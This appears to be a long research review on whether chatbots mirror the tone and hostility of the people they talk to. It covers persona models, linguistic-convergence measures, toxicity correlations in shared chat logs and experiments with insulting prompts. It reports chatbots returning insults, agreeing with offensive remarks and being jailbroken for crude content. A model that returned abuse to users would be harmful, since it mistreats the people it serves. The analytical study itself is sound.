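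Researchers have shown that a language model detects emotion in what it reads, and that some of its components can make what it writes emotional. They have not shown that detecting emotion activates those components. Wang and colleagues set the emotion by instructing the model or adjusting it directly, not by exposing it to an angry user. To show the link, researchers would have to send the model an insult, check whether the components for angry writing become active, and see whether disabling them makes the reply less angry.

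### Guessing who speaks next

A network could detect that a user is furious and still produce a calm answer, because plenty of people in its training text stay calm when somebody shouts at them. On one account, the tone of the answer depends on the kind of speaker the model infers from the text. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts from the fact that a speaker's persona persists from one text to the next. Identifying the persona from the first few lines makes the rest easier to predict, so training on prediction may teach a model to infer the persona and continue in character.

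*R²A* (2026) summarises a version of this idea that Marks, Lindsey and Olah published in 2026 as the persona selection model. A base model can simulate many personas, and post-training and the conversation together determine which one appears. In symbols, with z standing for a possible persona:

P(reply | conversation) = Σ P(z | conversation) × P(reply | conversation, z)

The sum runs over all the personas. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are only two. One is a patient clerk who insults customers in 1% of replies, and the other is a quarrelsome clerk who does so in 60%. If a polite conversation makes the quarrelsome clerk 2% likely, the chance of an insult is about 2%. If a hostile message raises the quarrelsome clerk's likelihood to 30%, the chance of an insult rises to about 19%, although each clerk's own rate of insults stays the same.

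On the persona account, post-training would keep the quarrelsome clerk an unlikely persona. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a post-trained model as good at predicting what one character, the Assistant, might say. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing and base models cannot, which fits the view that post-training creates a distinct character. This makes the persona account plausible, but it is still a hypothesis about mirroring. The formula describes the model's behaviour, as *R²A* says of its own similar equation. It does not require the network to have a separate part that chooses a persona.

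A stable persona can have more than one manner. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives the example of somebody who writes formally at work and casually to friends. On this view, a chatbot could answer the friendly user with "Ha, shit, so I did" and still be the same patient clerk, but "you lazy shit" would suggest that it had switched to a different persona.

### Sixteen models in other people's conversations

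It is easier to show that language models pick up the tone of a conversation than to explain why. Blevins and colleagues measured this behaviour by having models take over one side of existing human conversations. They used 707 everyday dialogues by learners of English, 1,000 conversations from film scripts and 1,000 interviews from the American radio network NPR. The model read at least five turns, then wrote the next one and every second turn after that until the end. The other speaker's lines stayed as they were in the original.

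The researchers tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3 families, each in base and post-trained versions. They scored how closely each line a model wrote resembled the previous turn in length, function words, names and general vocabulary. They scored the line the human had actually written and a random line from another conversation in the same way.

The models clearly converged. In 44 of 48 combinations of model and corpus, their lines matched function words better on average than a random line did. They also often overconverged, meaning that their lines resembled the previous turn significantly more than the human lines did. This happened in 62.5% of combinations for length and 79.2% for vocabulary. In the learners' dialogues, 76% of the words in a human line had not appeared in the previous turn, compared with 68% for the largest Llama base model.

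Post-training usually reduced convergence. The post-trained version of that Llama model used 73% new words, closer to the human figure, and the largest post-trained Gemma model matched the humans at 76%. But the largest Gemma model repeated more names after post-training. In the same dialogues, overlap in proper nouns was 1.5% for humans, 2.0% for the base model and 6.7% for the post-trained version, perhaps because assistants learn to repeat the specifics of a request.

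Some of the overconvergence reflects a model's own word habits rather than adaptation to the other speaker. Two lines that both lack a quantifier, a word like "some" or "many", count as matching, so a model that seldom uses quantifiers will score well. When a customer in one dialogue says "I will take ten", the human florist offers to add "some baby's breath". The Llama base model asks "Do you want them delivered?", which matches better because it has no quantifier. The largest post-trained Gemma model, by contrast, used conjunctions so often that it matched other speakers less than people did. Post-training may therefore lower convergence by giving a model strong habits of its own, without making it less responsive to the other speaker. This effect may be partly a by-product of post-training, but developers who train for a stable character aim for it deliberately.

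On most measures, the first line a model wrote resembled the earlier lines of the speaker it was replacing more than those of the other speaker. People show the same pattern. This bears on the persona account because the model's line evidently depended on whose turn it was writing, which simply continuing the surrounding style would not explain. If the same holds in ordinary chats, a chatbot that has sworn at the user once will be more likely to do it again, partly because its earlier reply is evidence of what kind of speaker it is.

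### A formula for convergence

Similarity scores can't easily show who moved towards whom. For real chats with ChatGPT, Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, used a measure that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Lee devised in 2011. Speaker A writes a message, speaker B replies, and t is any feature that a text either has or lacks:

Conv(B → A, t) = P(reply has t | message has t) − P(reply has t)

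The first term is how often B uses the feature right after A does, and the second is how often B uses it in general. A positive score means convergence, and a negative score means divergence.

In an invented example of 1,000 exchanges, users swear in 100 messages. The chatbot swears in 30 replies, 21 of them to messages that contained swearing. Its score for swearing is 21/100 − 30/1,000 = .18. A second chatbot, with a foul-mouthed persona, swears in 300 replies, 30 of them to messages that contained swearing. It swears ten times as often as the first, but its score is .30 − .30 = 0. It does not converge, because it swears at the same rate whether or not the user does.

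The formula solves one of the problems with single transcripts, since a chatbot that swears at everyone no longer appears to be mirroring its users. But "The damn thing's back" and "you lazy shit" both still count as swearing, and one swear word counts as much as ten. A shared topic can also produce a positive score, for example if the users who swear are mostly asking for help with the dialogue of a gangster film.

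### ChatGPT and its users

Blevins applied the formula to WildChat, a collection of about a million conversations that users of ChatGPT agreed to share. The sample had up to 5,000 conversations of two to ten exchanges in each of eight languages. For comparison, Blevins also scored English conversations between people, using the learners' dialogues and technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. The function-word figures are averages over nine classes, and the noun figures cover the 100 most common nouns that met Blevins's criteria in each collection.

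| Feature (English) | ChatGPT towards users | Users towards ChatGPT | Learners' dialogues | Ubuntu support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function words | .068 | .035 | .036 | .020 to .022 |
| Nouns | .442 | .141 | .132 | .103 to .104 |
| Negation | .213 | .081 | −.005 | .011 to .012 |

Users converged on ChatGPT about as much as people converge on each other, except in negation, where the scores in the two human collections do not differ significantly from zero. ChatGPT converged on its users about twice as much in function words and three times as much in nouns. ChatGPT's function-word scores were higher than its users' in all eight languages, ranging from .048 in Portuguese to .135 in Italian. Users' scores ranged from .016 in Chinese to .052 in Italian.

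The noun figure is the largest and probably the least informative about manner. The English list includes "code", "function", "file" and "error", and ChatGPT can hardly help someone with an error in a file without using those words. Blevins kept only nouns that have a synonym, so that each would involve a choice of words, but few programmers would call a file anything else. *Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, a 2026 conference paper on 148,484 chats from mainland China and Hong Kong, shows that topic and style can move in opposite directions. About 77% of the conversations converged in meaning, while about 57% diverged in language.

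Neutral exchanges can also raise the negation score, even though negation seems more closely tied to arguments, in which people often say "no" and "never". For example, the score rises when a user writes "don't use bullet points" and the chatbot replies "I won't use bullet points", or when a user asks why a program will not run.

The gap between ChatGPT and its users also depends partly on how the formula works. It is equivalent to taking how much more often t appears in both message and reply than chance would predict, and dividing that by the share of messages that contain t. ChatGPT writes much longer texts than its users, so more of them contain any given function word. The formula therefore divides by a smaller number when ChatGPT replies to users than when users reply to ChatGPT. Even with the same degree of association in both directions, ChatGPT would score higher.

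That can't be the whole explanation. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, used a measure without this imbalance on 1,319 of the longer English conversations in WildChat. They compared the mix of function words in each turn with that of the turn before it, and with that of a random turn from a different conversation. The difference between the two comparisons measures how far a speaker has adapted to their partner. It was 1.8 times as large for the chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, as for the users.

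### Early match or slow drift

These studies differ on whether models become more like their partners as a conversation goes on. Blevins found no consistent increase in similarity. Of 32 trends, covering the chatbot and users in eight languages and two kinds of feature, ten were significant, and these included both increases and decreases. Function-word scores, for example, rose over the conversation in Russian and fell in Portuguese.

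Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4o does most of its adapting in its first reply. In that reply, its match with its own user was .171 higher than its match with a random user. This gap averaged .068 over the next ten replies and showed no trend. Users grew slightly more like the chatbot with each turn, but only in their use of "I", "you" and related pronouns.

Kandra and colleagues found that GPT-4o's grammar changed gradually when it talked to itself. They used system prompts to give 17 versions of the model different ways of speaking, then paired them up to discuss what makes a day good. In the 124 usable conversations, a speaker was more likely to use a grammatical construction late in the conversation if its partner had used it early on. The effect was about as strong as in human telephone calls. The researchers then ran 506 usable conversations between one pair and compared the two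 speakers every 200 words. Their grammar grew steadily more alike, with the biggest change at the start. An ordinary conversation was therefore enough to slightly weaken the speaking styles that the system prompts had assigned.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence in *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue*. They tracked the complexity of each speaker's sentences over the course of a conversation. In most of their collections of human dialogue, the two speakers' sentences grew more alike in complexity, but in conversations between people and language models, none of the four measures showed significant convergence. A statistic combining the measures did show some convergence, but in a different pattern.

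Much of the disagreement comes from researchers asking different questions. Blevins measured how strongly each reply follows the message before it, and notes that two speakers can still become more alike over time even if this effect stays constant. The setting also matters. When two copies of GPT-4o talk, each adapts to a partner that is also adapting, so small changes can build up. If a human user keeps to their own style, the model has nothing further to adapt to after the first reply. Adaptation may also differ between grammar, pronouns and sentence complexity.

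If the results of Chen and colleagues apply to hostility, they would suggest that a chatbot is already as rude in its first answer as it is going to get. The results of Kandra and colleagues would suggest that rudeness escalates, but mainly where both sides keep responding to each other. Neither group studied a hostile conversation, so these are guesses to test.

### From function words to insults

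None of the convergence studies counted insults. A chatbot that never insulted anybody would have a convergence score of zero for insults but could still have ChatGPT's score of .068 for function words, because post-training treats the two kinds of word differently. Human raters prefer civil answers, but hardly any will mark a reply down for its number of prepositions. The figures for names and vocabulary show that post-training moved two kinds of convergence in opposite directions within one model.

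A base model could also mirror insults far more closely than it mirrors articles and pronouns. People match function words mostly without noticing, but they feel entitled to return an insult, and the training text may contain that pattern strongly enough for the model to learn it. Function-word matching therefore doesn't measure how strong the pull towards hostility is before post-training, or how much of it remains afterwards.

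The WildChat studies are also limited because they cover GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are several generations old and all come from OpenAI. Blevins could not separate the effect of OpenAI's post-training from that of text prediction. The open models in the earlier study allow that comparison, but only in scripted dialogues, interviews and language exercises.

The general mechanism does carry over. A reply depends on many features of the manner of earlier messages, usually at least as strongly as a person's reply would. In a base model, those features probably include hostility, but researchers have to measure whether the same is true of a finished chatbot. Toxicity scores for both sides of real conversations are more direct evidence than function words, though a shared topic can inflate these scores too. The cleanest test would send the same request politely and rudely and compare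 P(reply has t), where t is an attack on the other speaker, with or without swear words.

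## User and chatbot toxicity in real conversation logs

Logs of real conversations let researchers check whether rude users get ruder replies. The logs can contain a million conversations, too many to read by hand, so researchers run every message through a classifier, a program trained on human-labelled examples to recognise abusive text. It gives each message a toxicity score between 0 and 1, which estimates how rude or abusive the text is. For each conversation, the researchers average the user's scores and the chatbot's scores separately. They then calculate how closely the two averages correlate across conversations.

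Suppose a user's three messages score 0.02, 0.70 and 0.06 for toxicity, and the chatbot's replies score 0.01, 0.03 and 0.02. The averages, 0.26 and 0.02, become one data point. The user lost their temper once and the chatbot's replies stayed calm, but the averages don't show when the outburst came, what caused it or what the user was asking for.

### What the classifiers detect

The main log studies use two classifiers. Detoxify, a free program, was trained on online comments that people had labelled for abuse. It scores general toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults and attacks on someone's identity. OpenAI's moderation tool flags content that a company might want to block, in eight categories that include harassment, violence and sexual content.

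Detoxify and OpenAI's tool often disagree about which messages are toxic. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) ran both on their million ChatGPT conversations, the same collection Blevins used to measure convergence in function words. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05%, but both flagged only 3.73%. When the researchers checked messages that only one tool had flagged, most were toxic, so each tool had missed many toxic messages.

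Part of the reason is that the tools are built to detect different things. OpenAI's tool can flag a sex scene written in polite prose, while Detoxify is more likely to flag a stray "fuck". Detoxify was also trained on comments people wrote to each other, and *ToxicChat* (2023), a test set of 10,000 conversations between users and the chatbot Vicuna, contains kinds of toxicity that collections based on social media lack.

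Neither tool measures hostility specifically. According to OpenAI's tool, 88.51% of the toxic user messages in WildChat were sexual. That leaves about 0.7% of all user messages flagged only for other reasons, such as harassment or violence.

Individual scores can be odd. Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read 500 conversations in which OpenAI's tool had scored at least one message 0.25 or higher, and disagreed with the tool in 8% of cases. It had flagged a programmer's question, "how can I remove these children?", which referred to elements of a web page. It gave 0.36 to a question about a pornographic actress but 0.01 to a plainly pornographic request.

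Schneider and colleagues also warn that classifiers can miss implied abuse. Among the complaints about the job application letter, the friendly "Oh shit, you cut my last job, haha" would therefore probably get a higher toxicity score than "A child would have known better", although only the second is an insult.

### Five platforms in ShareChat

*SHARECHAT* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct log study of mirroring so far. It uses 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude that users made public with the share button, which creates a web page of the conversation. The researchers found these pages through the Internet Archive. The conversations contain 660,293 exchanges in 95 languages and date from April 2023 to October 2025, so even the newest are more than a year old.

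The table gives the percentage of messages that each tool flagged.

| Platform | Conversations | Users, Detoxify | Users, OpenAI | Chatbot, Detoxify | Chatbot, OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Grok | 14,415 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Claude | 946 | 5.6 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 3.1 |
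| All | 142,808 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 1.6 | 3.2 |

On four of the five platforms, Detoxify flagged users more often than the chatbot, while OpenAI's tool flagged the chatbot more often than users. The results may differ because much of what chatbots wrote was crude or sexual without attacking anyone. In Detoxify's averages, users scored higher than chatbots for insults and threats, but chatbots scored slightly higher for obscenity.

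Yan and colleagues counted a message as toxic if Detoxify scored it above 0.1, the threshold Zhao and colleagues had chosen after early trials. This threshold is low on a scale that runs to 1, so the Detoxify columns include many mild or doubtful cases.

Claude's 6.4% share of toxic replies comes from only 946 conversations. Detoxify flagged a toxic reply in just 4.8% of them, so roughly 250 toxic replies came from about 40 conversations, some of them probably long. On every other platform, the share of conversations with a toxic reply was higher than the share of toxic replies. A few people writing long, crude stories with Claude could have produced most of its toxic replies. Claude conversations also scored more than twice as high for obscenity as for insults, counting both speakers.

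To test for mirroring, Yan and colleagues correlated the users' and chatbots' average scores within each platform. They calculated Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order of the conversations, and Pearson's, which uses the size of the scores. Both are 0 when there is no relationship and 1 when the match is perfect.

| Platform | Spearman, Detoxify | Spearman, OpenAI | Pearson, Detoxify | Pearson, OpenAI |
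|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | .66 | .63 | .30 | .53 |
| Perplexity | .45 | .45 | .43 | .50 |
| Grok | .57 | .61 | .47 | .64 |
| Gemini | .65 | .61 | .33 | .57 |
| Claude | .63 | .52 | .64 | .80 |

The Spearman correlations range from .45 to .66 with Detoxify and from .45 to .63 with OpenAI's tool, and none is plausibly due to chance. Yan and colleagues conclude that more toxic users elicit more toxic replies on every platform.

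The rank correlations are less impressive than they look because they depend mostly on harmless conversations. In about 89% of conversations, neither speaker wrote anything that Detoxify scored above 0.1. Spearman's method still ranks all of these, and a difference between 0.0006 and 0.0009 can count as much as a much larger one. Even in polite conversations, both the user and the chatbot will probably score slightly higher when discussing a murder trial than when discussing cooking.

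Pearson's correlation gives more weight to the few conversations with high scores. For ChatGPT it falls to .30 with Detoxify, so the users' averages account for only about 9% of the variation in the chatbot's. OpenAI's tool gives higher Pearson figures, so the relationship seems to hold among the more toxic conversations too. The .80 for Claude may depend heavily on a few dozen of those conversations.

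Unsupported languages may also have raised the Detoxify correlations. The rates exclude languages that Detoxify does not support, which removed 27% of the material, but the correlations cover over 99% of the conversations on every platform, so they seem to include those languages. If Detoxify scores text in these languages slightly too high, it would raise the scores of both speakers in the same conversation. But OpenAI's tool produced similar rank correlations, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

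People also choose which conversations to share. Yan and colleagues suspect that users share chats they consider appropriate or valuable, which would lower the toxicity rates. Selective sharing could also raise the correlation between user and chatbot toxicity. Users who swear at a chatbot might find it funny when it swears back, and share those exchanges more often than ones where it apologizes. If so, the shared conversations will show a correlation even if the full set of conversations does not.

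### Higher rates in older logs

OpenAI's tool flagged 6.05% of user messages and 5.18% of chatbot messages in WildChat, compared with 2.9% and 3.2% in ShareChat. Zhao and colleagues also applied it to LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million conversations with 25 language models from April to August 2023, and it flagged 3.08% of user messages and 4.12% of chatbot messages. They checked only 1,000 examples from that collection, so these percentages are probably based on fewer than a hundred flagged messages from each side.

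The higher WildChat rates probably have a lot to do with how the researchers collected the data. They offered free access to ChatGPT without an account, in return for permission to publish the chats. Anonymous access could attract people who want pornography from a chatbot and would rather not ask for it from their own account, though knowing that researchers will read their messages might make people behave better.

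Updates to a chatbot also affect how toxic its replies are. In April and May 2023, the share of toxic messages in WildChat was higher for ChatGPT than for its users. ChatGPT's share then dropped sharply and stayed below the users' share. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to an update that OpenAI made on 27 June. Two versions of a chatbot can therefore reply very differently to the same sort of rude or sexual prompt, so any correlation from these logs applies only to the models of the time.

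### How often users are hostile

A user who asks for an obscene story may have nothing against the chatbot. Searchable, a commercial analytics firm, has the most recent figures on people who swear at chatbots or insult them. It examined messages that Americans sent to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude between September 2025 and September 2026. There were 8 million messages, according to the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ*.

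About a third of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot during the year. *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?*, a report by the American radio station NEWStalk 870, cites a rate of 19.1 derogatory words per 10,000. Men used 33% more such words than women. Carpenter and De Angeli's figure for the chatbot Jabberwacky was about fifty times as high, but they counted offensive language more broadly.

Hostile messages can be rare even if a third of users send one in a given year, because a single outburst is enough for a user to be counted. Someone who sends 400 messages a year, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of swearing at the chatbot in each, has about a 33% chance of doing so at least once.

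葉 (2026) reported in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* that 52% of hostile messages came after the chatbot had ignored instructions, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% came after it had refused a request or lectured the user. Searchable also found that complaints with swearing were less likely to end in a solution, but this may be because harder problems make people swear more.

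These numbers warrant some caution because Searchable has a commercial interest in publicity, and it ranked states and cities by rudeness, which local news outlets like to report. NEWStalk 870 describes the measure as a count of swear words and slurs, so it may include friendly swearing and miss insults that contain neither.

Academic studies are not a good substitute, because they usually report toxicity rather than hostility towards the chatbot. The closest figure is probably from WildChat, where OpenAI's tool flagged 0.7% of messages for something other than sex. These include violent stories and hateful essays as well as insults to ChatGPT, so insults may have been rarer, although the tool also misses some abuse. The figure is consistent with Searchable's finding if most users lose their temper only now and then.

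Schneider and colleagues' reading of LMSYS-Chat-1M supports the point about mistakes. In one conversation, the chatbot offered code for a neural network, and the user answered "Go fuck yourself". Other users swore because the chatbot had refused a request or said it lacked the information.

### Why a correlation is not mirroring

As with convergence scores, a shared topic can raise both speakers' toxicity scores without any mirroring. This can happen when a conversation includes crude film dialogue, or when a user politely asks for a translation of an abusive text message from a former partner or discusses a massacre for a history essay.

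A small share of requests for crude fiction is enough to produce a correlation between user and chatbot toxicity. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 conversations, 900 users want help with ordinary tasks and 100 want crude fiction. A classifier marks each speaker in each conversation as toxic or not.

| Request | Toxic users | Toxic replies to them | Other users | Toxic replies to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
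| Ordinary tasks | 50 | 1 (2%) | 850 | 17 (2%) |
| Crude fiction | 80 | 48 (60%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| All | 130 | 49 (38%) | 870 | 29 (3%) |

This chatbot produces toxic text 2% of the time in ordinary tasks and 60% of the time in crude fiction, whether or not the user's own language is toxic, so it does not mirror its users. But across all 1,000 conversations, toxic users get toxic replies 38% of the time and other users 3% of the time. The correlation between user and chatbot toxicity is .43, close to the lowest Spearman correlations in ShareChat (.45, for Perplexity), and all of it comes from the 100 users who wanted crude fiction.

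WildChat users submitted seven well-known jailbreak prompts almost 10,000 times. These prompts try to trick a chatbot into producing forbidden material. Only 211 people used one of them, Narotica, 3,903 times, and at least one of the classifiers flagged 62% of the replies. Schneider and colleagues found that toxicity in LMSYS-Chat-1M was highest in role-play. *Comprehensive Assessment of Toxicity in ChatGPT* (2023) reports that creative writing tasks were up to twice as likely as other tasks to produce toxic text, and that a prompt's toxicity score may not predict the reply's well.

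Schneider and colleagues also identified what led to the most toxic message in each of their 500 conversations. Usually the user had demanded toxic content or provoked it, for instance by telling the chatbot to act as a pirate with permission to insult them. Sometimes the user only hinted at it, as when one asked for funnier names for a newsreel company covering the Battle of Midway and the chatbot suggested "Sink the Japanese". Chatbots rarely gave toxic replies that users hadn't invited.

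In this set, every emotional outburst came from a human. The chatbots showed negative emotional reactions only when users had instructed them to, as in role-play. This is some of the best evidence from chat logs against the idea that chatbots mirror hostility, at least for the mostly small models of 2023. But the researchers traced the origin of only the most toxic message in each conversation. If a user wrote "Go fuck yourself" and the chatbot answered with a milder insult, they would trace the user's message, and the chatbot's insult might not appear in the results.

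The chatbot can also start a quarrel. If it mocks a user's spelling and the user swears at it, the average toxicity of both rises, and the correlation looks the same as if the user had started it. Schneider and colleagues found that large jumps in toxicity came from users much more often than from chatbots, frequently in the first message. Users therefore usually introduce the toxicity, though often by asking for toxic content.

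### Isolating the effect of tone

Researchers could get more out of the logs by keeping the messages in order. Instead of averaging each speaker's scores, they could predict the score of every reply from what came before it:

Cₜ = a + b × Uₜ + c × Cₜ₋₁ + r + error

Here Cₜ is the toxicity score of a reply, Uₜ is the score of the user message it answers, and Cₜ₋₁ is the score of the chatbot's previous reply. The number a is a baseline, and r adjusts for the type of request. The number b measures how much more toxic replies become as the user's messages become more toxic, when the type of request and the toxicity of the previous reply are the same. In the invented example, b would be zero. Including the previous reply helps distinguish a chatbot that returns abuse from one that was already abusive.

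Adjusting for message type works only if the types are narrow enough. Yan and colleagues had a small Llama model sort user messages into 24 topics, and it agreed with human labels 82% of the time. They could have used these labels to compare messages on the same topic, but they correlated user and chatbot toxicity scores only within platforms. Even if they had, their fiction category would have grouped bedtime stories with gangster scenes.

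The order of messages can also mislead. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, users who had asked for something obscene sometimes followed up with an innocent "Tell me more", so an obscene reply to a polite message may be due to the earlier request. A researcher would need to label what the user wants at each point in the conversation, and ideally whether each insult is aimed at the other speaker or belongs to a story.

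A researcher could avoid most of these problems by rewriting a hostile complaint from a log as a polite request for the same thing, then sending both versions to the same chatbot after the same earlier messages. The researcher would have to send each version many times, because the chatbot's replies vary by chance.

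## Experiments that expose models to hostile language

Experimenters choose what a model reads, so they can avoid the main problem with chat logs, where a crude topic can raise both speakers' toxicity scores. Their results still look contradictory, and much of the difference depends on what they ask the model to do. In some experiments nearly every hostile prompt leads to hostile text, while in others the model stays civil and at most gives a shorter answer.

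To test how a model responds to "you useless piece of shit", a researcher could have it continue a text that contains the line, have it write the reply of a character who has just heard the line, or send the insult to the chatbot as an angry user would. A rude reply means that the chatbot has insulted its user only in the third test, where it answers for itself. In the first two, rude output may only show that the model predicts text or writes fiction well.

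### Continuing a hostile text

In the best-known early test, RealToxicityPrompts (2020), Samuel Gehman and colleagues collected about 100,000 sentence beginnings from the web and had models such as GPT-2 finish each one 25 times. They scored the results with Perspective API, a Google classifier that rates a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Toxic beginnings usually led to toxic endings, and harmless beginnings sometimes did too. Nobody had trained these models to be polite, and sentences that start with an insult seldom become polite later.

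Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026), in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*, ran a similar test on seven older open models. They tested both the base model and a post-trained version for two of the seven.

| Model | Toxic prompts (%) | Non-toxic prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 98.75 | 20.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 62.79 | 2.58 |
| Mistral 7B, base | 99.50 | 21.67 |
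| Mistral 7B, post-trained | 79.26 | 4.67 |

These percentages are probably the share of prompts that led to toxic text, although Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores. An average of 98.75% would be higher than the 0.84 they give as Llama's expected maximum, and every figure in the study for non-toxic prompts matches a whole number of prompts out of 1,200.

On that reading, post-training cut Llama's toxic continuations of harmless prompts by seven eighths, but its toxic continuations of toxic prompts by only about a third. The gap in toxic continuations between the two kinds of prompt was 78 percentage points in both base models. It shrank to 60 points in the post-trained Llama and to 75 in the post-trained Mistral. Post-training therefore made the models less toxic overall but removed only part of their dependence on the prompt. The toxic and harmless prompts also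 differ in subject, so the gap does not measure the effect of tone alone. Some of the prompts break off in the middle of a dirty joke, which is hard to finish without being crude.

In one example from the study, the prompt ended mid-insult, after "you entitled". The model completed somebody else's sentence with "useless piece of shit", then replied as an assistant, "I can't engage with that kind of language". A classifier that gives the whole output one score doesn't separate the completion from the reply.

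### Agreeing with offensive remarks

In *Just Say No* (2021), Ashutosh Baheti and colleagues had GPT-3 and DialoGPT, a model trained on Reddit conversations, reply to Reddit threads. People then labeled whether each reply, human or generated, agreed with the comment before it. Among the human replies, 42% agreed with offensive comments and only 13% with inoffensive ones. DialoGPT had learned this pattern and was about twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with an inoffensive one. Baheti and colleagues suspected that Reddit users who disagree with an offensive comment often don't reply, so the replies a model learns from come mostly from people who agree.

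This finding often appears beside evidence of toxic replies, but agreeing with an offensive comment is closer to sycophancy than to mirroring, because a chatbot can endorse a slur in clean language. The effect of agreeing also depends on whom the comment targets. Most offensive comments on Reddit attack somebody outside the conversation, so a chatbot that agrees with them joins the attack, whereas a chatbot that agrees with a user who calls it useless is insulting itself.

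### Imitating people from their posts

In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) had six models from Google, Mistral and DeepSeek imitate 1,186 X users who had argued about the 2024 American presidential election. Each model replied to a post that the real user had also answered, so the researchers could compare the two replies.

The models received only the user's political leaning in one condition, and the user's name, profile and 30 of their earlier posts in the other. About 5% of the real users' replies were toxic, defined as a Perspective API score above 0.6. Models given only the political leaning wrote few toxic replies. All the models became more toxic to some degree when given the 30 posts, and Google's models exceeded the human rate.

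To find out whether a model had gone further than the person it was imitating, Nudo and colleagues ranked its reply against the 30 posts:

P(t) = (number of the 30 posts with a toxicity score of t or less) / 30

Here t is the toxicity score of the model's reply. If a model reproduced a user's habits, its replies should fall above the middle of the range about as often as below it. Its reply should be the most toxic of all 31 texts only about once in 31 attempts, or 3% of the time. In most cases, the models' replies instead tended to fall above the middle. The distribution for Google's models, especially the smaller one, peaked sharply at the top, where the reply is at least as toxic as any of the 30 posts.

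If a user's posts are nearly all courteous, even a mild reply with one irritable sentence may rank as more hostile than most of them. That explains how models could exceed individual users' usual hostility without exceeding the overall 5% rate. The instructions also limited replies to 100 characters, and a classifier may score the same rude words higher in a short message than in a longer one.

The models also exaggerated harmless habits. More than 87% of the human posts had no emoji and 96% had no hashtag, yet Mistral's models put them in about half of their replies. This suggests that the models were caricaturing users, and that toxicity was one of several features they overdid. The prompt also told them to write as a user with a particular personality and tone, so their replies show how a model imitates a rude user rather than how it would talk to one.

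### ChatGPT in five disputes

Tantucci and Culpeper's study, *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, drew headlines in 2026 about chatbots that answer rudeness with rudeness. It used the five filmed disputes over parking and driving that had served as evidence of reciprocity among humans. At each turn of a dispute, the researchers gave ChatGPT the exchange so far, including the latest human turn, and asked for "the most plausible response" by the next speaker to the previous one. They then asked it to explain its choice. ChatGPT sometimes requested confirmation that the material was for academic research.

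The researchers scored both sets of turns on the scale they had used for the human disputes, where "you fucking idiot" gets 5 before the adjustment for length.

ChatGPT was less impolite than the people it stood in for. Its turns averaged about 1.0 on this scale, compared with about 1.6 for the human turns. The statistical model estimates the difference at 0.53, with a 95% credible interval (the range that very probably contains the true value) of 0.08 to 0.97. Much of the difference came from swearing and other impolite words, which people used about three times as often as ChatGPT did.

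ChatGPT often replaced the humans' obscenities with sarcasm. It used implied impoliteness in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% for the humans. In one dispute, a man criticised a driver's parking, and the driver asked what it had to do with him. The man answered with a stream of obscenities about people who take up the spaces for families, whereas ChatGPT wrote "I'm just pointing it out—it's called being considerate". When the driver threatened to smash the man's glasses into his face, the man called him a cunt, whereas ChatGPT wrote "real tough guy, aren't you?"

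ChatGPT's turns became ruder as the disputes went on. Later ones included "you speccy little gobshite", which mocks a man for wearing glasses, and a threat to key somebody's car. Occasionally ChatGPT was ruder than the person it replaced. A woman who came upon the quarrel over the parking space said "Excuse me" and asked the man to move. In her place, ChatGPT told him to get a grip because it was "a parking space, not a war zone".

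### Problems with the dispute study

In these experiments, the researchers described a driver threatening a man in a car park and asked ChatGPT what the man would plausibly say next. An insult was often the right answer, but nobody insulted ChatGPT itself. In its explanations, ChatGPT treats the speakers as characters, noting for example that "C has two main options", escalating or justifying himself. These explanations may not reveal how the model arrived at its replies, but they fit the task. A model can predict what an angry person would say without becoming hostile to its own users.

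The scale also favours ChatGPT. Sarcasm adds nothing to the score, so "real tough guy, aren't you?" can earn at most one point, for "you", apart from the adjustment for length. Since ChatGPT was almost three times as likely to insult people by implication, its lower score may partly reflect rudeness that the scale doesn't count.

Tantucci and Culpeper conclude that ChatGPT matched the impoliteness of the preceding turns about as well as people did. They base this on a difference of 0.10 between humans and ChatGPT, with an interval from −0.44 to 0.65. That interval is too wide to show that the two were equal, because it includes a difference of 0.53, the size of the gap in overall impoliteness that the study treats as real.

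The measure seems to be the difference between a turn's score and the previous turn's score. The average difference can also be close to zero without any matching. If a speaker answers a turn that scores 0 and a turn that scores 6 with a 3 each time, the differences are +3 and -3. They average to zero, although the other person's rudeness had no effect on the speaker's answers. To test for matching, the researchers would need to check whether higher-scoring turns got higher-scoring answers.

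The claim that ChatGPT grew ruder rests on an estimated rise of 0.08 points per turn, or about one point every 12 or 13 turns. The text of the accepted manuscript gives an interval of 0.1 to 0.14, which excludes the estimate, but the appendix gives 0.01 to 0.14, so the text almost certainly has a misprint. The corrected interval is still wide. At its lower end, ChatGPT would take 100 turns to become one point ruder, far longer than an argument over a parking space is likely to last.

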